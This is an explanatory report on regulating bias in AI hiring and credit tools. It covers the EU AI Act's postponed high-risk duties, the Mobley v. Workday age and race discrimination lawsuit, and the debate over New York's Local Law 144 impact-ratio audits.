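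The European Union's AI Act classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, check their data for possible bias and make human oversight possible. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU has postponed them without fixing them.

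As passed in 2024, the Act addresses missing group labels more directly than New York's law does. It lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This permission does little to help a company that has never collected such data. The Act also doesn't require developers to publish selection rates by group, and most developers of hiring and credit systems can assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

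### Mobley v. Workday

In a closely watched US case, Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. Many large employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Mobley claimed that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday says that it is only a vendor and rejected nobody.

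No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that used its tools. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants with age claims to sue as a collective, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, she refused to dismiss the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

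On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, that different companies built the three features at issue, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. It also says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

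That last comparison is weak evidence in either direction. Most job applications fail with or without AI, so people suing over rejections will report them from both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at each kind. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records obtained for the lawsuit do not contain it. A Local Law 144 report would not have helped, because the law requires auditors to report on sex and race but does not require them to report on age. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

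### Does publishing ratios improve hiring?

Supporters of publication can point out that before Local Law 144, applicants and researchers had almost no figures from commercial hiring tools. Eightfold's report lets outsiders see that records are missing and question its use of the median. They could do neither if the company had only said that it tested for bias. Publication could also help employers compare vendors and embarrass those with poor results.

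Critics worry that the audits mainly serve to certify tools. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. Eightfold, by contrast, states that no audit can certify a model as free of bias. Gerchick and colleagues consider the audits inadequate for evaluating bias, even when companies follow the law exactly.

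Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that Local Law 144 led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether their applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools. Human recruiters also discriminate, as the experiments with fictitious applicants showed, and the law does not require anyone to publish impact ratios for recruiters' decisions.

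No one has yet shown that publishing ratios narrows the gaps between groups. Gerchick and colleagues could compare reports from 2023 and 2024 in only 13 cases. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, so comparing their ratios might not show whether hiring had changed. Employers had also replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so the earlier figures would have been lost if the researchers had not saved them.

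The critics make the stronger case about the current reports, but they mostly object to what the law leaves out. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public register that keeps every report, results at the thresholds employers actually use, and bounds that account for missing data. With those, researchers could follow one employer's ratios for the same job from year to year. The harder problem is that an employer with no data on race or sex can submit an audit based on test data about invented applicants, while one that asks its applicants may have to publish an embarrassing ratio. Stricter reporting rules would give employers more reason not to ask, unless the city also stopped accepting test data from employers that have plenty of real applicants.
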